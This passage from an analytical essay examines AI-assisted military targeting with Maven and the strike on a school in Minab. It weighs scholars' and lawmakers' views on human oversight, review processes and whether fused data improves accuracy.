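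He relies heavily on Fyfe's study of the British-led shifts in 2003, which is weak evidence for the reasons given earlier. The strikes on the embassy in Belgrade and the school in Minab also count against the simplest version of his view, because reviewers had weeks to check the embassy's file and years to check the school's. A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the file against outside evidence and has the authority to stop the strike.

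A narrower version of Baker's claim is still defensible. In both cases somebody noticed a problem, but the analysts who doubted the embassy file could not get their doubts to the right person, and the note about the school was in a tool that the targeting staff did not use. A routine meeting between the analyst who wrote the note and the people who kept the list might have saved the school, and an efficiency drive would cut that kind of meeting. Baker asserts, but does not show, that Maven's introduction ended any such meetings.

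He also objects to calling Minab an "AI error", because the phrase hides the people who decided to compress the process and to start the war. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof reaches a similar conclusion in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), which compares the school strike with two earlier American strikes. One hit a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after a misidentification. The military called these a "tragic incident" and a "tragic mistake". Her comparison makes it harder to treat Minab as a new kind of failure introduced by new software.

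At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics also warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That worry is reasonable for targets that software finds during a war, but it fits Minab less well, because American analysts had had since 2016 to authenticate that building.

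### Summers on whether to strike

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, is concerned less with errors of identification than with whether a lawful strike is good policy. He starts from British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could strike a target in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser answers "should we?" The legal question has fairly settled rules, but the policy question has none, because a lawful strike can still anger a country whose help a peace settlement will need, split a coalition, or lose the trust of the people who supply intelligence.

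Summers accepts that Western armies cannot keep their present form of human oversight while targeting at machine speed. He wants allied governments to decide now, before fully integrating AI systems, which judgements must stay with people, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. He argues that this is urgent because AI changes how decisions are made, and a judgement hidden within a process is much harder to regulate than a weapon, which governments can ban or restrict.

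His second question would probably not have prevented the strike on the school. A policy adviser reading that file would have seen a Revolutionary Guard building beside a naval base, and might well have approved the strike. The missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz are a better test of the question. They were presumably lawful targets, and a policy adviser might have asked how soon Iran could rebuild them and what the strikes would gain in the meantime. American doctrine already requires a similar link between target and objective, which rushed staff have often filled in with a stock phrase.

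The number of strikes is a problem for Summers too, because nobody can weigh the politics of 1,000 strikes in a day. Governments could decide in advance on whole classes of target, as NATO governments did for air defences in 1999, and judge individually only the sites that are near civilians or unusually important politically. But this works only if the target files identify those sites correctly. The building at Minab was misclassified, so it would not have received the extra scrutiny.

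### The case for fused data

Defenders of targeting software argue that speed and fused data make strikes more accurate, and they have a surprisingly good argument in Minab. The facts that would have saved the school were spread across an analyst's note, satellite images and the school's website, and no one had put them together. Maven is designed to combine scattered information like this. A program could compare the coordinates of all 6,000 targets with public maps of schools and clinics in less time than an analyst needs to open one file, so a faster process need not be less careful.

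However, Maven was already in use, and the school stayed on the list. An automatic comparison would have helped only if someone had built it in and commanders had been required to act on its results. They had reportedly bypassed one set of warnings, perhaps because those warnings were too general. If a database marks most of its entries for a country as out of date, commanders can't heed the marks without stopping almost everything, and may learn to click past them instead. A warning that a particular building appears on public maps as a school would be much harder to dismiss.

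The results do not yet support the defenders. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence in the Somali data that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The White House claimed that every target in Iran was a legitimate military one, which Minab contradicts. According to official figures cited by Amnesty International USA, American and Israeli air strikes killed at least 2,362 civilians, including 383 children. Calculating an error rate from that toll would require knowing how many strikes Israel carried out and which deaths came from mistaken targets rather than valid targets near civilians.

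### Proposals in Congress

Lawmakers have concentrated on getting the facts. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played in selecting targets and making legal determinations. The Senate's draft defence bill would restrict three-quarters of his travel budget to force the release of details about the strike on an Iranian girls' school, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). Cancian advised the military to review its target lists more closely and at regular intervals.

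These proposals would not stop commanders from counting targets struck. Senator Kaine came closest to a different measure when he asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. The Pentagon could answer partly by counting, for example, the targets that went onto the strike list with a concern still unresolved. That count would have missed the problem with the Minab file unless it included the note in the unconnected tool, and a commander under pressure to keep the count low could discourage analysts from raising concerns. Counting reviews instead would have made the file look sound, because staff had reviewed the building several times.
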